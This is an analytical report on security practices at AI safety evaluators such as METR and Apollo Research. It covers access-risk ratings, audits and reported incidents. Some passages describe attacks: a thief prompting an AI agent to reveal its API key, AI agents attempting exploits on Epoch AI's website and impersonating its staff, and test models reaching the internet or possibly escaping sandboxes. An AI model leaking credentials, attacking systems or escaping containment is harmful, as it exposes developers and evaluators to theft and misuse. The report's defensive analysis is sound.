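It is hard to explain why the matrix leaves the cell for "tools and environment" and credential compromise blank, meaning not applicable. The study places API credentials under "tools and environment", and another of its tables links that type of access to credential compromise. For many evaluators, an API key is the most valuable thing a thief could take, so a reader who relied on the matrix alone might overlook an obvious danger.

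The matrix also has no separate row for reduced-safeguard models. It rates query access as a high risk for jailbreaks, but nobody needs to jailbreak a helpful-only model, so a stolen key to one is more dangerous than a stolen key to the public version. An evaluator that used the matrix to plan its security would have to add this distinction itself.

### What the ratings are based on

The ratings are expert judgements, informed by research and public incidents. Nobody has counted how often each type of access leads to each kind of breach, and a "high" rating doesn't mean a breach is likely. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings "merely indicative" and expect others to revise them as evidence accumulates. They don't report how many experts agreed with each rating.

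The evidence is uneven too. The study adds citations to many of the matrix's cells so that readers can tell documented risks from theoretical ones. For example, it cites research on model theft through repeated queries and on backdoors planted by fine-tuning. But it has no citations in the columns for credential compromise and access persistence, or in the row for evaluation data and results. These parts matter most to a typical evaluator, which holds credentials and transcripts but no weights.

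The ratings may still be right. Security specialists have long experience with stolen passwords and forgotten accounts, and the study's argument that these problems make every other risk worse is convincing. An attacker with a working login can do anything its owner could, whatever the type of access. But the matrix is more useful as a checklist for discussions between a developer and an evaluator than as a way to rank arrangements.

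Some of the study's conclusions also depend on how one reads its ratings. The study names query access and evaluation data as the types with the lowest overall risk, but the only type with no high ratings is access to configuration, which means settings such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model).

### Who is responsible for which controls

For each risk, Hurel and colleagues suggest technical, procedural and contractual controls. These are the main ones.

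| Risk | Technical | Procedural | Contractual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Watermarked outputs, secure hardware, no export of data | Session logs, staff screening, evaluators' policies for storing transcripts | Protection of intellectual property, destruction of data |
| Capability reconstruction | API access limited to the task | Need-to-know approval, review of queries | Ban on collecting data for distillation |
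| Jailbreak | Isolated fine-tuning | Time limits on adversarial testing | Agreements on responsible disclosure |
| Weaponisation | Access tiers based on clearance or scope | Vetting of evaluators | Prompt notice to the developer of dangerous capabilities, protection for good-faith research |
| Accidental exposure | Tools that prevent data loss | Security training, plans for unexpected discoveries | Notice of incidents, joint security standards |
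| Credential compromise | Multi-factor authentication, hardware keys, least privilege | Training, monitoring for unusual activity | Notice of breaches, security assessment before access |
| Access persistence | Credentials that expire automatically | Regular access checks, termination checklists | End dates, a search for dormant accounts |

Model manipulation has no row, even though the matrix rates it high under write access. Some of the other controls, such as isolated fine-tuning, would help, but the study doesn't specify who should check a model for tampering after an evaluator has worked on it.

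The study assigns the developer all seven sets of technical controls and the procedural controls against capability reconstruction. The developer and evaluator share responsibility for the remaining 13 sets, and the evaluator is not solely responsible for any.

There is a good argument for putting most of the technical work on developers, because they run the servers, issue the credentials and decide what each one can do. They also have far more money and security staff than a nonprofit with a few dozen employees. A developer that limits a key to one model for three weeks protects itself even if the evaluator is careless. But this division of work doesn't work for systems the evaluator owns.

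The study's division makes sense for multi-factor authentication at sign-in. A developer can require it when a researcher signs in to the developer's website to create an API key. Only the developer can build that check, and it can apply the same rule to every evaluator.

The researcher then copies the key into a program on the evaluator's cloud server. The program sends the key with every request, without anyone entering a code from a phone. An attacker who guesses the password to the evaluator's cloud account could copy the key without going through the developer's login page. Multi-factor authentication on the cloud account might stop this attack, but only the evaluator can turn it on.

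The same goes for email, shared documents and the server where the evaluator keeps its transcripts. Least privilege also depends on both parties, because the developer decides what a key can do and the evaluator decides which of its staff can use it. The developer's data loss prevention tools can't stop an evaluator from publishing the wrong database.

The study's technical column may be meant to cover only the access that a developer provides, and the security assessment listed under contractual controls could include a check of the evaluator's own logins. OpenAI's rules for ordinary suppliers are simpler and require the suppliers themselves to use multi-factor authentication. The study's table would have been clearer if it had listed multi-factor authentication twice, once for the developer's systems and once for the evaluator's.

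Calling a control "joint" can make it unclear who is responsible for it. One of the joint controls is that evaluators should have policies for storing, transferring and keeping transcripts, which only the evaluator can write and follow. If each side assumes that the other is monitoring for unusual activity, it may be that neither is. A contract could avoid this by requiring the developer to monitor how the key is used and the evaluator to monitor the server where it is stored.

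### Toward a common standard

Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to advanced models. Developers decide case by case and expect different things of evaluators. The study recommends a common vocabulary, agreed security practices and regular sharing of information about incidents. It advises evaluators to request only the access each test requires and urges them to work more closely with cybersecurity professionals, who have dealt with stolen credentials and leaked data for decades.

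The study gives equal weight to the danger of requiring too much security. Its first recommendation, according to Hurel and colleagues' online summary, is that security concerns should not hinder safety-critical testing. A standard that only the largest firms could afford would leave fewer evaluators and might exclude those with the most relevant expertise.

The study lists the AI Evaluator Forum, a new association of evaluation organizations, among the groups that could work on shared practices. The Forum's voluntary standard, AEF-1, is mainly meant to secure minimum levels of independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Evaluators want these conditions from developers, so a developer that wanted proof of an evaluator's security would probably have to look elsewhere.

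Other industries require assessors to meet a security standard themselves. One example is the US defence department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors can protect sensitive but unclassified government information. At its second level, contractors must meet 110 requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, on matters such as access control, staff training and incident response. Private firms carry out many of the assessments.

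Under the programme's 2024 rule, such a firm must first pass a second-level assessment itself, conducted by a government team. Its assessors must undergo background investigations, and the firm must disclose foreign ownership or influence. An assessor that visits many contractors learns the weaknesses of all of them, so one break-in at its offices could help an attacker against every contractor. The same reasoning applies to AI evaluators.

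Unlike the EU code, CMMC names the standard that an assessor has to meet and has someone other than the assessor's customers check that it does. An AI evaluator that passed a comparable assessment could show the same certificate to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which would make it harder for any of them to cite vague security concerns to keep the evaluator out.

The defence scheme would need changes to suit AI evaluators. It protects information, so it would do little to keep a model inside its test environment. Its assessors mostly examine other organizations' security, while an AI evaluator may hold a credential that lets it run a dangerous model. Meeting its 110 requirements would also be expensive for a small nonprofit, particularly one that tests only public models. A standard for AI evaluators could instead become stricter as their access increases, with a short list of controls for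 testing public models and an independent assessment before anyone gets a helpful-only version.

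## What evaluators say they do, and what an audit checked

The contracts are mostly secret and the public rules specify few controls, so the best public evidence about evaluators' security comes from the evaluators themselves. METR has published the most. In February 2026 it described how it protects unreleased models and developers' secrets, and its website also has an accountant's report on the design of its controls. Most other evaluators publish only general principles or nothing, though they may have protections they haven't disclosed.

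### An unreleased model at METR

When a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model, METR assigns the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". METR explained in February that staff use the codename even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, and that they call the developer the "playful-panda lab". This mainly prevents accidental leaks, because someone who overhears a conversation learns only that METR is testing something. A codename gives less protection against a thief who reads the transcripts, because the model might mention its own name or its maker.

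At METR, only the researchers who work directly on an evaluation may know which developer built the model, what the model can do and when the tests will take place. Other staff can still see most of METR's methods, test tasks and computer systems. The restriction reduces the number of people who could leak the information and the number of accounts worth stealing. It probably also makes puzzling results harder to investigate, since a researcher can't ask just anyone in the office to look at them.

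METR also separates its code by who can read it. Its agents, the programs that let a model use tools and work through a task, are public, and its core team can read the code that analyses the results. For each evaluation, METR makes secret copies of this code that only the project's researchers can open. Otherwise, an engineer who adapted the code to a new model could leave clues, such as the model's name or the amount of text it accepts, in a file that outsiders read.

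To send a prompt to the model playful-panda, a researcher first signs in through METR's central login service. It accepts only FIDO2, a method that uses a physical key or a trusted device to prove the user's identity. FIDO2 resists phishing because the key won't respond to a fake login page. Most of METR's services also accept logins only from devices that METR has approved. The researcher then connects to METR's private network, where an internal proxy checks each request for an authorization token before relaying it to the model.

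A stolen password alone should therefore be useless. An attacker who took over a researcher's logged-in laptop could do more, but should reach only the models that researcher is allowed to use. A proxy can also keep the developer's API key off researchers' machines, though METR doesn't say whether its proxy does this.

Researchers can see transcripts of a model's answers on METR's evaluation platform only if they are authorized to access that model. METR also encrypts certain sensitive material, which only approved devices can decrypt, so someone who broke into the cloud storage could not read it. The access permissions protect a transcript only if staff store it in the right place, which they failed to do with METR's faulty transcript viewer.

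Laptops need their own protection, because a malicious program on a researcher's machine could read a transcript after the researcher passes the login checks. METR manages its computers centrally, installs updates automatically and blocks programs it hasn't approved. Staff must use a separate browser profile for METR's systems, which lets METR control the browser extensions too.

The last layer is monitoring, which matters most against people who already have valid access, whether disloyal employees or thieves with a working credential. Most of METR's platforms send their logs to a central system that checks for signs of hijacked accounts, unauthorized access to data and odd behaviour on laptops. After the attacks in spring 2026, METR also began monitoring its API keys for unusual use. Software prompts staff to confirm new logins and escalates any alert left unresolved after 12 hours. Twelve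 hours is long enough to copy a large collection of transcripts if nobody looks at the alert sooner.

These measures protect information and access to models, and none is specifically for containment. METR's February post was about confidentiality, so it is poor evidence either way about how well METR contains the models it tests.

### Leaks in conversation

METR's confidentiality policy sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted to a small group inside the organization. It covers information about funding, policy work and relationships with developers as well as models. Staff start the names of documents and chat channels with the level, so nobody has to remember which rules apply. Software enforces some of the rules. For example, nobody can share a document outside METR without first marking it for that purpose.

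The policy also limits what staff may say publicly about developers. They may say that METR found one company's model better than another's at general autonomous tasks, if public information supports it. They should not say that no company's model comes close to doing a particular task, because a listener who knows that METR tests unreleased models could think the remark covers those models too.

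METR warns staff about meeting rooms with thin walls and about the titles of calendar events, which can appear on room-booking screens.

New METR employees get one-to-one training in which a colleague asks them sensitive questions in a realistic setting and they practise answering. The policy supplies standard replies. The training addresses a problem that software can't solve: an employee at a party may be asked whether METR has tried a rumoured model, and an awkward pause could reveal as much as an answer. METR also runs background and reference checks during hiring.

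METR staff report possible lapses in a dedicated chat channel, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses and reviews what went wrong in each. It also praises people who handle confidential matters carefully. This makes sense because the log depends on people admitting mistakes, which they are less likely to do if they expect punishment. METR hasn't published the number of slips or any examples, so outsiders can't tell how often the rules fail.

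### How a SOC 2 examination works

All of this is METR's own account, but an independent accountant has also given an opinion on one of its systems in a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the rules for these reports. An organization describes a system and lists the controls that protect it, and its management signs a statement that the description is accurate. The accountant then examines the evidence and gives an opinion.

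The accountant compares the controls with the institute's criteria, which come in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The criteria are broad. One requires an organization to authorize users before giving them credentials and to remove the credentials when their access ends. The organization chooses how to do this, perhaps with a regular review of accounts and a checklist for departing staff. Two organizations with favourable reports can therefore have very different security, which is less likely under the US defence department's fixed list of requirements for contractors.

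A Type 1 report assesses the design of an organization's controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how the controls worked over a period. For example, if an organization promises to review everyone's access each quarter, the accountant preparing a Type 1 report judges whether such reviews would help keep access properly restricted. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also asks for records of the reviews and reports any that staff missed.

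Ordinary software firms often get the more demanding kind of SOC 2 report, Type II. minware's *SOC 2 Type II Report* (2025) covers a full year, while Automation Consultants' *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025) covers six months and includes tables on the accountant's tests.

The result is an accountant's opinion about a particular system, though many organizations, including METR, call it a certification. Its value depends on which system the accountant examined and how.

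### What METR's accountant examined

METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* is a Type 1 report by Insight Assurance, an accounting firm. It assesses the design of METR's controls as of August 1, 2025, and the firm signed it on December 16. The report covers the platform METR uses to run evaluations, including the machines that carry out the tests, the stored results, the proxy that connects to models, and the web viewer for transcripts.

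METR had about 30 staff at the time. The report divides them into leadership, research, engineering, policy and operations, with no separate security team. METR hired a security lead only in 2026.

Insight Assurance concluded that METR had designed and implemented the platform it described. It also concluded that the controls were suitably designed to meet METR's security commitments, provided that METR's controls worked effectively and that Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform, carried out its share of the controls.

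The accountant did not examine Amazon, and assumed that it guards its data centres and destroys old hardware. METR reviews Amazon's own SOC 2 report every year. This division of work is reasonable, because a burglary at an Amazon data centre is probably a smaller danger to a 30-person nonprofit than a mistake in the settings of its own cloud account.

The report also leaves out developer sandboxes and non-production accounts, where engineers try out software before the organization relies on it. This exclusion matters more because engineers often relax the rules on experimental systems, and a forgotten experiment can still contain a working credential. The researcher's server from which attackers stole METR's key in March 2026 was probably outside the scope of the examination, so the accountant could have been right about the platform without having looked at that server.

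The audit examined METR only in the security category, although the institute also has criteria for confidentiality. The two overlap, since controls on who can log in also protect secrets. The report's description of the platform mentions codenames, separate teams, short data retention and client-side encryption that only approved devices can decrypt. But it presents these as examples of methods METR has used to protect partners' information, which doesn't commit METR to using them in every evaluation. The report's formal list of controls includes encryption of portable devices, but not codenames or client-side encryption.

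### Eight of the controls

The formal list has dozens of entries, many of which appear under several criteria. These eight are among the most relevant to an evaluator.

| Subject | METR's control | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Login | A unique username, password, multi-factor authentication "and/or" SSH keys (files that identify a user to a remote machine) | Use of a stolen or guessed password |
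| Permissions | Access that depends on a person's job | Misuse by insiders, and wide damage from one hijacked account |
| Access reviews | A check every quarter of who has access | Permissions that people no longer need |
| Departing staff | A checklist for removing access on time | Use of a former employee's account |
| Encryption | Encryption of sensitive stored data, and of confidential data sent over public networks | Theft of stored files or interception of traffic |
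| Network | Separate segments that block unauthorized access to customer data | An intruder's movement from one system to another |
| Detection | Continuous monitoring of the network for intrusions | Break-ins that other controls failed to prevent |
| Software changes | Testing, review and approval before a change takes effect | Mistakes that expose data |

Most of these controls would suit any software company. One is a rule about deleting customers' data when they "leave the service", although METR alone operates the platform. Standard controls still have value, because evaluators face many of the same attacks as other firms, but the list barely covers the particular dangers of testing unreleased models.

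The login control in the report is looser than the one METR described in February, when it said that its central login service accepted only FIDO2. The report's "and/or" wording seems to allow weaker combinations, so it doesn't confirm the stricter rule. METR may have tightened its practice after August 2025, or it may have described a strict practice in standard terms.

METR gives itself three days to remove a departing employee's access, while OpenAI's published rules for ordinary suppliers allow one business day. But METR aims to apply critical security updates within three days, and OpenAI gives its suppliers up to 60 days to fix critical weaknesses. OpenAI's rule on yearly audits uses a Type 2 report as its example, so a Type 1 report might not satisfy it. It isn't clear that these rules apply to evaluators, and the differences don't show that METR has broken any agreement.

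In its description of the platform, METR also commits to penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The list of controls mentions only vulnerability scans, which are automated searches for known flaws. METR said in February that it does security testing at least once a year, but it hasn't published the results.

The listed controls barely address containment. According to the description, the platform runs evaluations in "secure, sandboxed environments", but no control specifically requires METR to limit which outside systems a model can reach, or to stop a test if the model escapes the sandbox. The controls on firewalls and network segments are meant to keep unauthorized people away from METR's data.

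### What the report supports

The audit report is better evidence than a promise on a website because an independent firm examined METR's platform and concluded that METR had suitable controls in place on one date. METR published the whole report, so outsiders can also see what the audit excluded and compare the wording of each control with what METR says elsewhere.

The report contains no tests of whether the controls worked over time. It describes METR's plan to review access every quarter, for example, but doesn't establish whether METR did so in the following quarter. According to the report, people make mistakes and can get around controls, and controls can become inadequate as conditions change. METR's platform was already changing, and after August 1 its staff moved from Vivaria, its older evaluation software, to a newer system based on a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute.

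The report also doesn't measure how well METR could resist a skilled attacker. The accountant assessed the controls against security commitments that METR had set for itself, which don't name a class of attacker that METR should be able to stop. This kind of examination can establish that an organization has intrusion detection, but testing whether it would catch a careful professional would require a realistic break-in attempt.

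METR does not appear to have published a Type 2 report since then, and at the end of August 2026 it still cited only the Type 1. A Type 2 examination could be under way, since the accountant needs months of records, or METR may have shared a newer report privately with its partners. The accountants' institute lets organizations display its SOC logo for only 12 months after a report's date, so METR's permission would end in December 2026. This limit covers only the logo, but it reflects how quickly such an opinion becomes outdated.

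A Type 2 report covering spring 2026 would be especially useful because attackers targeted METR during those months, so the accountant would have had real incidents to compare with METR's procedures for detecting and handling them.

### What other evaluators publish

There is much less public information about other organizations. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) lists some controls in general terms. SecureBio has published the principles it follows when assessing models. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* and Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* describe how each company tests AI systems for security weaknesses. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models and isn't a typical evaluator, but it is a useful comparison. Its *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* reports a completed audit.

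| Organization | Published security controls | Published result of an outside assessment | How to ask for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Detailed list covering logins, devices and monitoring | SOC 2 Type 1, with the full report | A contact address for security questions |
| Apollo Research | Short general list | None apparent; certification in progress in November 2025 | Details available to partners on request |
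| SecureBio | Rules for hazardous information and test questions | None apparent | None apparent |
| Irregular | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent |
| Gray Swan | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent |
| Goodfire | Information on a dedicated security site | SOC 2 Type 2, with a public summary | Full report available on request |

"None apparent" means only that the organization doesn't seem to have made the information public. An evaluator can have strong controls and an excellent audit report that it shares only with the developers it works with.

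In an early policy, Apollo Research said that "for obvious reasons" it didn't discuss its information security practices in public, but it did describe how it limited what its own staff knew. Each project was classed as public, private or secret, and new projects stayed secret until somebody made the case for lowering the level. Apollo also proposed internal software that would show researchers "model 1" instead of the developer's name. This could go further than METR's codenames, because even the person running the tests might not know whose model it was.

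By November 2025 Apollo had disclosed more about its security measures, listing strong authentication, role-based access, protection for laptops and email, physical security and logging. It also said it was working towards a SOC 2 Type 2 report and certification under ISO 27001 (information security) and ISO 42001 (management of AI systems). It does not appear to have announced achieving any of the three since.

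Apollo's job advertisements are more informative than its policies. In 2026, Apollo Research's *Senior Security Engineer* advertised for the company's "first dedicated security hire", who would report to the chief executive and build up the security programme. The engineer would lead certification "as needed to meet partner requirements" and convince developers' security teams that Apollo met the standard for continued work with them. This suggests that some developers check evaluators' security privately, even though they haven't published their requirements.

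An organization advertising for its "first dedicated security hire" may already have someone responsible for security. An earlier advertisement, Apollo Research's *Security Operations Engineer*, mentions a chief information security officer who already handled certification, threat analysis and relations with AI labs. By August 2026, its *Security Engineer* advertisement named three people on a combined infrastructure and security team.

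The August advertisement also lists projects for the new engineers. They would redesign Apollo's cloud systems to limit the damage from any single stolen credential, hijacked device or misbehaving AI agent. They would also strengthen the sandboxes in which agents run, and build an automated system from scratch to investigate security alerts. Apollo's staff put about 400 billion tokens a month through AI agents, which the company says makes it a target. The plans show that parts of the security programme were still being built while Apollo was testing unreleased models for most of the leading developers. They don't show that the existing protection was poor, since well-defended companies also plan improvements.

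Under its published rules, SecureBio withholds hazardous biological details from its reports and redacts developers' confidential business information. It also keeps some test questions to itself and adds canary strings, unique pieces of text that help it detect whether its questions have leaked. The rules don't cover logins, laptops or where SecureBio stores its transcripts.

Those would be useful to know, because SecureBio receives sensitive access. For a week in April 2026, it had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the interface's biology filter switched off. SecureBio reported that the models themselves still refused many dangerous requests, so they were not helpful-only versions. But a thief with the right credential could still have used an unreleased model without one of its safeguards. OpenAI says it requires strict security for sensitive access, so SecureBio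 probably had technical controls that it hasn't described, though their quality is unknown.

Irregular and Gray Swan are security companies and presumably have some internal controls, but expertise doesn't prove good practice. According to an OpenAI statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), a misconfigured test environment at Irregular let models reach the public internet. METR can train 30 employees one at a time, but Gray Swan couldn't do that with the more than 23,000 outside testers in its network. If it gave them access to an unreleased model, it would have to rely much more on technical limits.

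A general list of defences like METR's reveals very little that would help an attacker. Someone who reads that METR uses FIDO2 mostly learns that fake login pages are unlikely to work. Evaluators, like developers, still have some reason to keep the details of their defences private.

Goodfire publishes the outcome of its audit without the details. It says that its Type 2 examination found no exceptions, meaning that the accountant's tests showed no control failing. It provides the full report on request and offers everyone a SOC 3 report, a public summary of the same audit. Evaluators that worry that publishing details would help attackers could do the same, and the public would at least know that an accountant had tested their controls over a period of months.

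## Reported attacks on evaluators

On August 31, 2026, METR reported two security incidents from that spring. In March someone stole one of its API keys, and in May hackers searched its public systems for a way in. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information either time, but it considers both incidents near misses.

### The key stolen in March

A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher had deliberately made the server reachable from the internet and relied on a Google login to keep strangers out. The server held an API key for METR's general account, which gives access only to public models. The researcher had no access to unreleased models or developers' secrets.

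The login check was part of an application that METR calls "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote most of it from plain-language instructions. When the check stopped working, the application failed open and let everyone in. It gave no warning, and the server stayed open to the public for several days.

METR suspects that the attacker found the server through a public log of new website certificates. Websites need a certificate for encrypted connections, and the issuer normally records the site's address in such a log. Anyone can search these logs for addresses with words related to AI agents, then visit the sites before their owners notice a mistake. If so, the attacker was probably looking for any exposed key and may not have known that the server belonged to an evaluator's employee.

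The theft took little skill. The attacker prompted one of the agents to reveal its API key and added an SSH key to the server, which would have preserved the attacker's access even if the researcher had fixed the login page. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits. METR lost no money because the developer had provided the credits for free.

Criminals can sell stolen access to a model even if anyone may use it. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that criminals feed stolen AI keys into gray-market services within minutes of getting them, according to Smith's *AI Token Jacking*. Customers of these services use models through somebody else's account. In one case the charges reached nearly $1 million before the victim stopped them. METR hasn't said what its attacker did with the credits, but resale would explain how one thief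 could use so many.

### Three weeks without an alarm

The attacker's use averaged about $29,000 a day, and METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed.

METR's evaluations use large and irregular amounts of tokens, and its tests of unreleased models produce many strange error messages. These include rate-limit errors, which appear when an account has used the most it is allowed in a given time. A thief who used up the allowance would cause the same errors, but METR's staff had grown used to seeing them when nothing was wrong.

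METR's internal dashboard also did not show all users how many requests the developer had rejected for exceeding the limit, so a researcher who wondered about the errors might have had no easy way to check.

Finally, the key ran on free credits, so there was no large bill to alert anyone, and METR had no way at the time to set a spending limit on this kind of key.

Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes a theft from a small paying customer, a team of three developers in Mexico whose Google key was stolen in February. They usually spent $180 a month, and two days of theft raised that to $82,000, about 455 times as much. METR hasn't published its normal usage, so outsiders can't tell how large its own spike was by comparison. Free credits help evaluators afford their work, but they evidently meant that METR didn't get the simple warning of an unusually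 large bill.

The developer could presumably also see the use of the key. METR says its staff recognized that the increase didn't come from an evaluation, traced it to the researcher's server and alerted the developer. This suggests that the developer had not raised the alarm itself. The RUSI study by Hurel and colleagues makes monitoring for unusual activity a joint responsibility, but in March neither side seems to have stopped the misuse for three weeks.

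Least privilege was probably the control that helped most. The researcher's key worked only for public models, so the thief got little besides computing time. A thief with a key to a helpful-only model could have done far more harm and might have been harder to notice, since a few hundred dangerous questions cost very little and would hardly show up among millions of ordinary requests. Spending alarms are good at catching people who resell access in bulk, but they often miss someone who wants a few particular answers.

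### The campaign in May

In early May, an unnamed source warned METR that hackers were targeting it. METR says the attackers appeared to be after money and may have wanted access to the most advanced models. They used AI agents heavily to automate their search for weaknesses.

Attackers tried credential stuffing against METR, which means trying large numbers of passwords stolen from other websites. They also tried to obtain tokens that let an application into an account without a password, scanned METR's newly launched services, and sent staff phishing messages. METR does not mention any successful logins. Its login service accepts only FIDO2, which may have prevented them.

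METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its own staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated how far the attack had gone. This was cautious, but disruptive for an organization whose work depends on that data. A larger company might have had enough security staff to investigate while keeping its systems running.

METR's faulty transcript viewer was online during the same period. It let visitors run read-only queries on a database. By default the queries returned only public data, but the bug made it possible to bypass this limit and, in principle, read sensitive outputs that staff had stored there by mistake.

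After an outside security researcher privately reported the bug, METR took the query tool offline and paid the researcher a reward. METR's staff had also taken the tool down earlier, along with the other public services, when they learned of the attack, but they restored it a few days later without noticing the bug.

The attackers had sent requests to the query tool before METR learned that it was a target. METR describes this as a passing probe within a much broader search, and says they did not try the tool again when it came back online. The organization found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read anything unpublished. METR considers it highly unlikely that they got the sensitive transcripts, which would have required them to find the bug, work out how to exploit it, pick out the right records and download them, all without causing one error message.

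That reasoning is fairly persuasive, because people working out how to exploit a bug usually make failed attempts first, and these tend to leave errors behind. But it depends on complete records. METR has since expanded its logging of database queries, so its records from early May may have had gaps. Its detailed argument also covers only one group of attackers, though anyone on the internet could have reached the tool. METR doesn't say how long the flaw existed, how many sensitive transcripts were in the database or which developers' models had produced them.

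### Controls that were already in place

METR had described strict protections weeks before the March theft, and an accountant had approved the design of many of them. The table compares the main causes of the two incidents with those controls, which are taken from METR's February post and its SOC 2 report.

| Cause | Existing control | Why it did not help | Scope of the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
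| An API key on a personal server | Managed laptops, and a private network and proxy for reaching models | The server was not one of METR's machines | Probably outside, like other experimental systems |
| A faulty application on the open internet | Testing, review and approval of software changes | The application was a researcher's own tool, outside METR's main platform | Probably outside |
| Three weeks of unnoticed use | Central logs, and alerts when systems pass preset thresholds | METR was not yet watching API keys for unusual use | Alerting on the platform was inside; use of this key elsewhere probably was not |
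| A bug in the public query tool | Software testing and continuous scans for known weaknesses | Neither found the bug | Unclear |
| Sensitive outputs in the wrong database | Permission to read transcripts only from authorized models | The permissions did not protect data stored in the wrong place | Unclear |

The public viewer that failed in May was either a separate program from the "web viewer" covered by the accountant's audit or the result of a later change, because METR described the platform's web pages as accessible only to authorized users on the private network. The audit also took place nine months before the attack, and a scan for known weaknesses can easily miss a new mistake in an organization's own code.

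The audit also covered secrets management, the system for storing keys and passwords. Secure storage does little to protect a key once a staff member copies it to another machine. In March, a researcher moved a credential out of METR's protected systems, and before the May attack someone put sensitive data in a database meant for less sensitive material, so neither incident required an attacker to defeat METR's strongest defences.

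A small research organization probably can't eliminate this kind of mistake. Researchers need to try new software quickly, and METR says its protections are meant to create little friction for people who work only with public models. Applying every control to every experiment would slow that work for limited benefit. Separating low-risk from high-risk work is a reasonable compromise, as long as nothing valuable crosses the boundary by accident.

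### What METR changed

After finding the source of the March theft, METR immediately revoked all of the researcher's access. It shut the server down, copied its contents for investigation, replaced every credential on it, and copied and wiped the researcher's laptop. Calif, METR's security consultant, checked METR's findings and independently searched for signs of a wider break-in. METR says the investigation found that the attacker had compromised only the one key.

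The main changes since then are these:

- a security lead, with plans to hire a full-time security engineer as well;
- a separate environment for public applications, designed so that a mistake there can't expose internal data;
- monitoring for unusual use of API keys, and spending alerts on keys where possible;
- credentials that expire sooner, and narrower permissions;
- a security review before researchers put an application on the internet;
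- clearer and broader rules about putting METR's credentials or data on outside machines.

METR has also shut down old systems that attackers could have targeted, reduced some of the needless alerts that staff might learn to ignore, and hired Calif to run further simulated attacks. Its account is current as of July 30, and METR does not appear to have published any findings about the two incidents since then.

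Separating the public systems would probably do the most to prevent another incident like the one in May, because it should work even when nobody notices a bug. It wouldn't help if someone copied sensitive transcripts into the public environment by mistake, so METR would still need a check on what enters that environment, such as software that rejects transcripts from any model not on an approved list.

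Shorter-lived credentials would have only partly limited the March theft, because the attacker also had lasting access to the server through the SSH key and could have taken each new credential as it arrived. The security review is more likely to prevent the whole sequence, but only if researchers request one. Someone who sets up a server privately for a quick experiment may not think of it as publishing an application, and so may not request a review.

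Usage monitoring is valuable because METR can use it without knowing where all its keys are. If a key is suddenly used for far more requests than usual, or is used while its owner is asleep, METR can revoke it before finding the exposed machine. It is hard for an evaluator to decide what counts as unusual, since a legitimate evaluation can also start late on a Friday and use a huge number of tokens. Researchers could register large tests in advance, so that an unregistered surge triggers an alert.

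### A contractor's access to Claude Mythos Preview

The METR thief got only public models. In April 2026, outsiders reportedly got into a restricted one through somebody who already had a login.

Anthropic announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to a few dozen organizations so they could test and secure their systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum began using the model on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and an anonymous source. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported the story.

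One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE reports that the group combined this person's credentials with details stolen earlier from Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that those details concerned Anthropic's past practices and helped the group guess where the model was. So a breach at one supplier apparently made a login from another more useful.

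Guessing a model's location should not be enough to use it. The contractor's login may have carried too much permission. If it had worked only for models the contractor was supposed to test, and Mythos was not one of them, Anthropic's system would have refused the request. Alternatively, the contractor may have had legitimate access to Mythos, and one worker shared it with friends. Better permissions would fix the first problem, but sharing by an authorized user is much harder to prevent. Anthropic could have made sharing more difficult by accepting the login only from approved devices, as METR does for most of its services.

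Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment. It said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. That would make the case considerably worse, but the claim comes from one anonymous person.

The group reportedly used Mythos regularly but avoided hacking tasks so as not to attract attention. Monitoring for attempted cyberattacks would have found nothing, and modest use by a few people would be unlikely to trigger a spending alert. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, who thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. His number is a guess, but evaluators face the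 same problem, since each additional person with a login makes misuse more likely, even if every organization involved has strong technical defences.

The reports don't name the contractor, and it may not resemble METR or Apollo Research. Companies that pay people to rate a model's answers also evaluate models, but they don't independently assess the models' dangers. The case is good evidence that attackers can reach a restricted model through outside firms that have access to it, but weaker evidence about the security of specialist safety evaluators.

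An evaluator may also become a target during another evaluator's tests. In October 2026, AI agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organization that publishes AI benchmarks, and impersonated staff during an evaluation involving another firm, Trajectory Labs. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports three such events and no access to private data. No other intrusion at an evaluator in 2025 or 2026 appears to have been made public.

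### The limits of incident disclosure

The public cases are too few to show how often attackers succeed against evaluators. Most of the detail comes from METR, which publishes more about its security than its peers do. An evaluator that has announced no breach may have excellent defences, or it may have kept its breaches private. Its contract might require it to do so, since OpenAI's published clauses for evaluators make a wide range of information confidential.

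Some breaches probably also go unnoticed. METR took three weeks to stop a thief who was using about $29,000 of credits a day. In May, it learned that it was under attack only after a warning, and it learned about the bug in its viewer from an outside researcher. If someone copied a few transcripts from a less watchful organization, the theft might never be reported.

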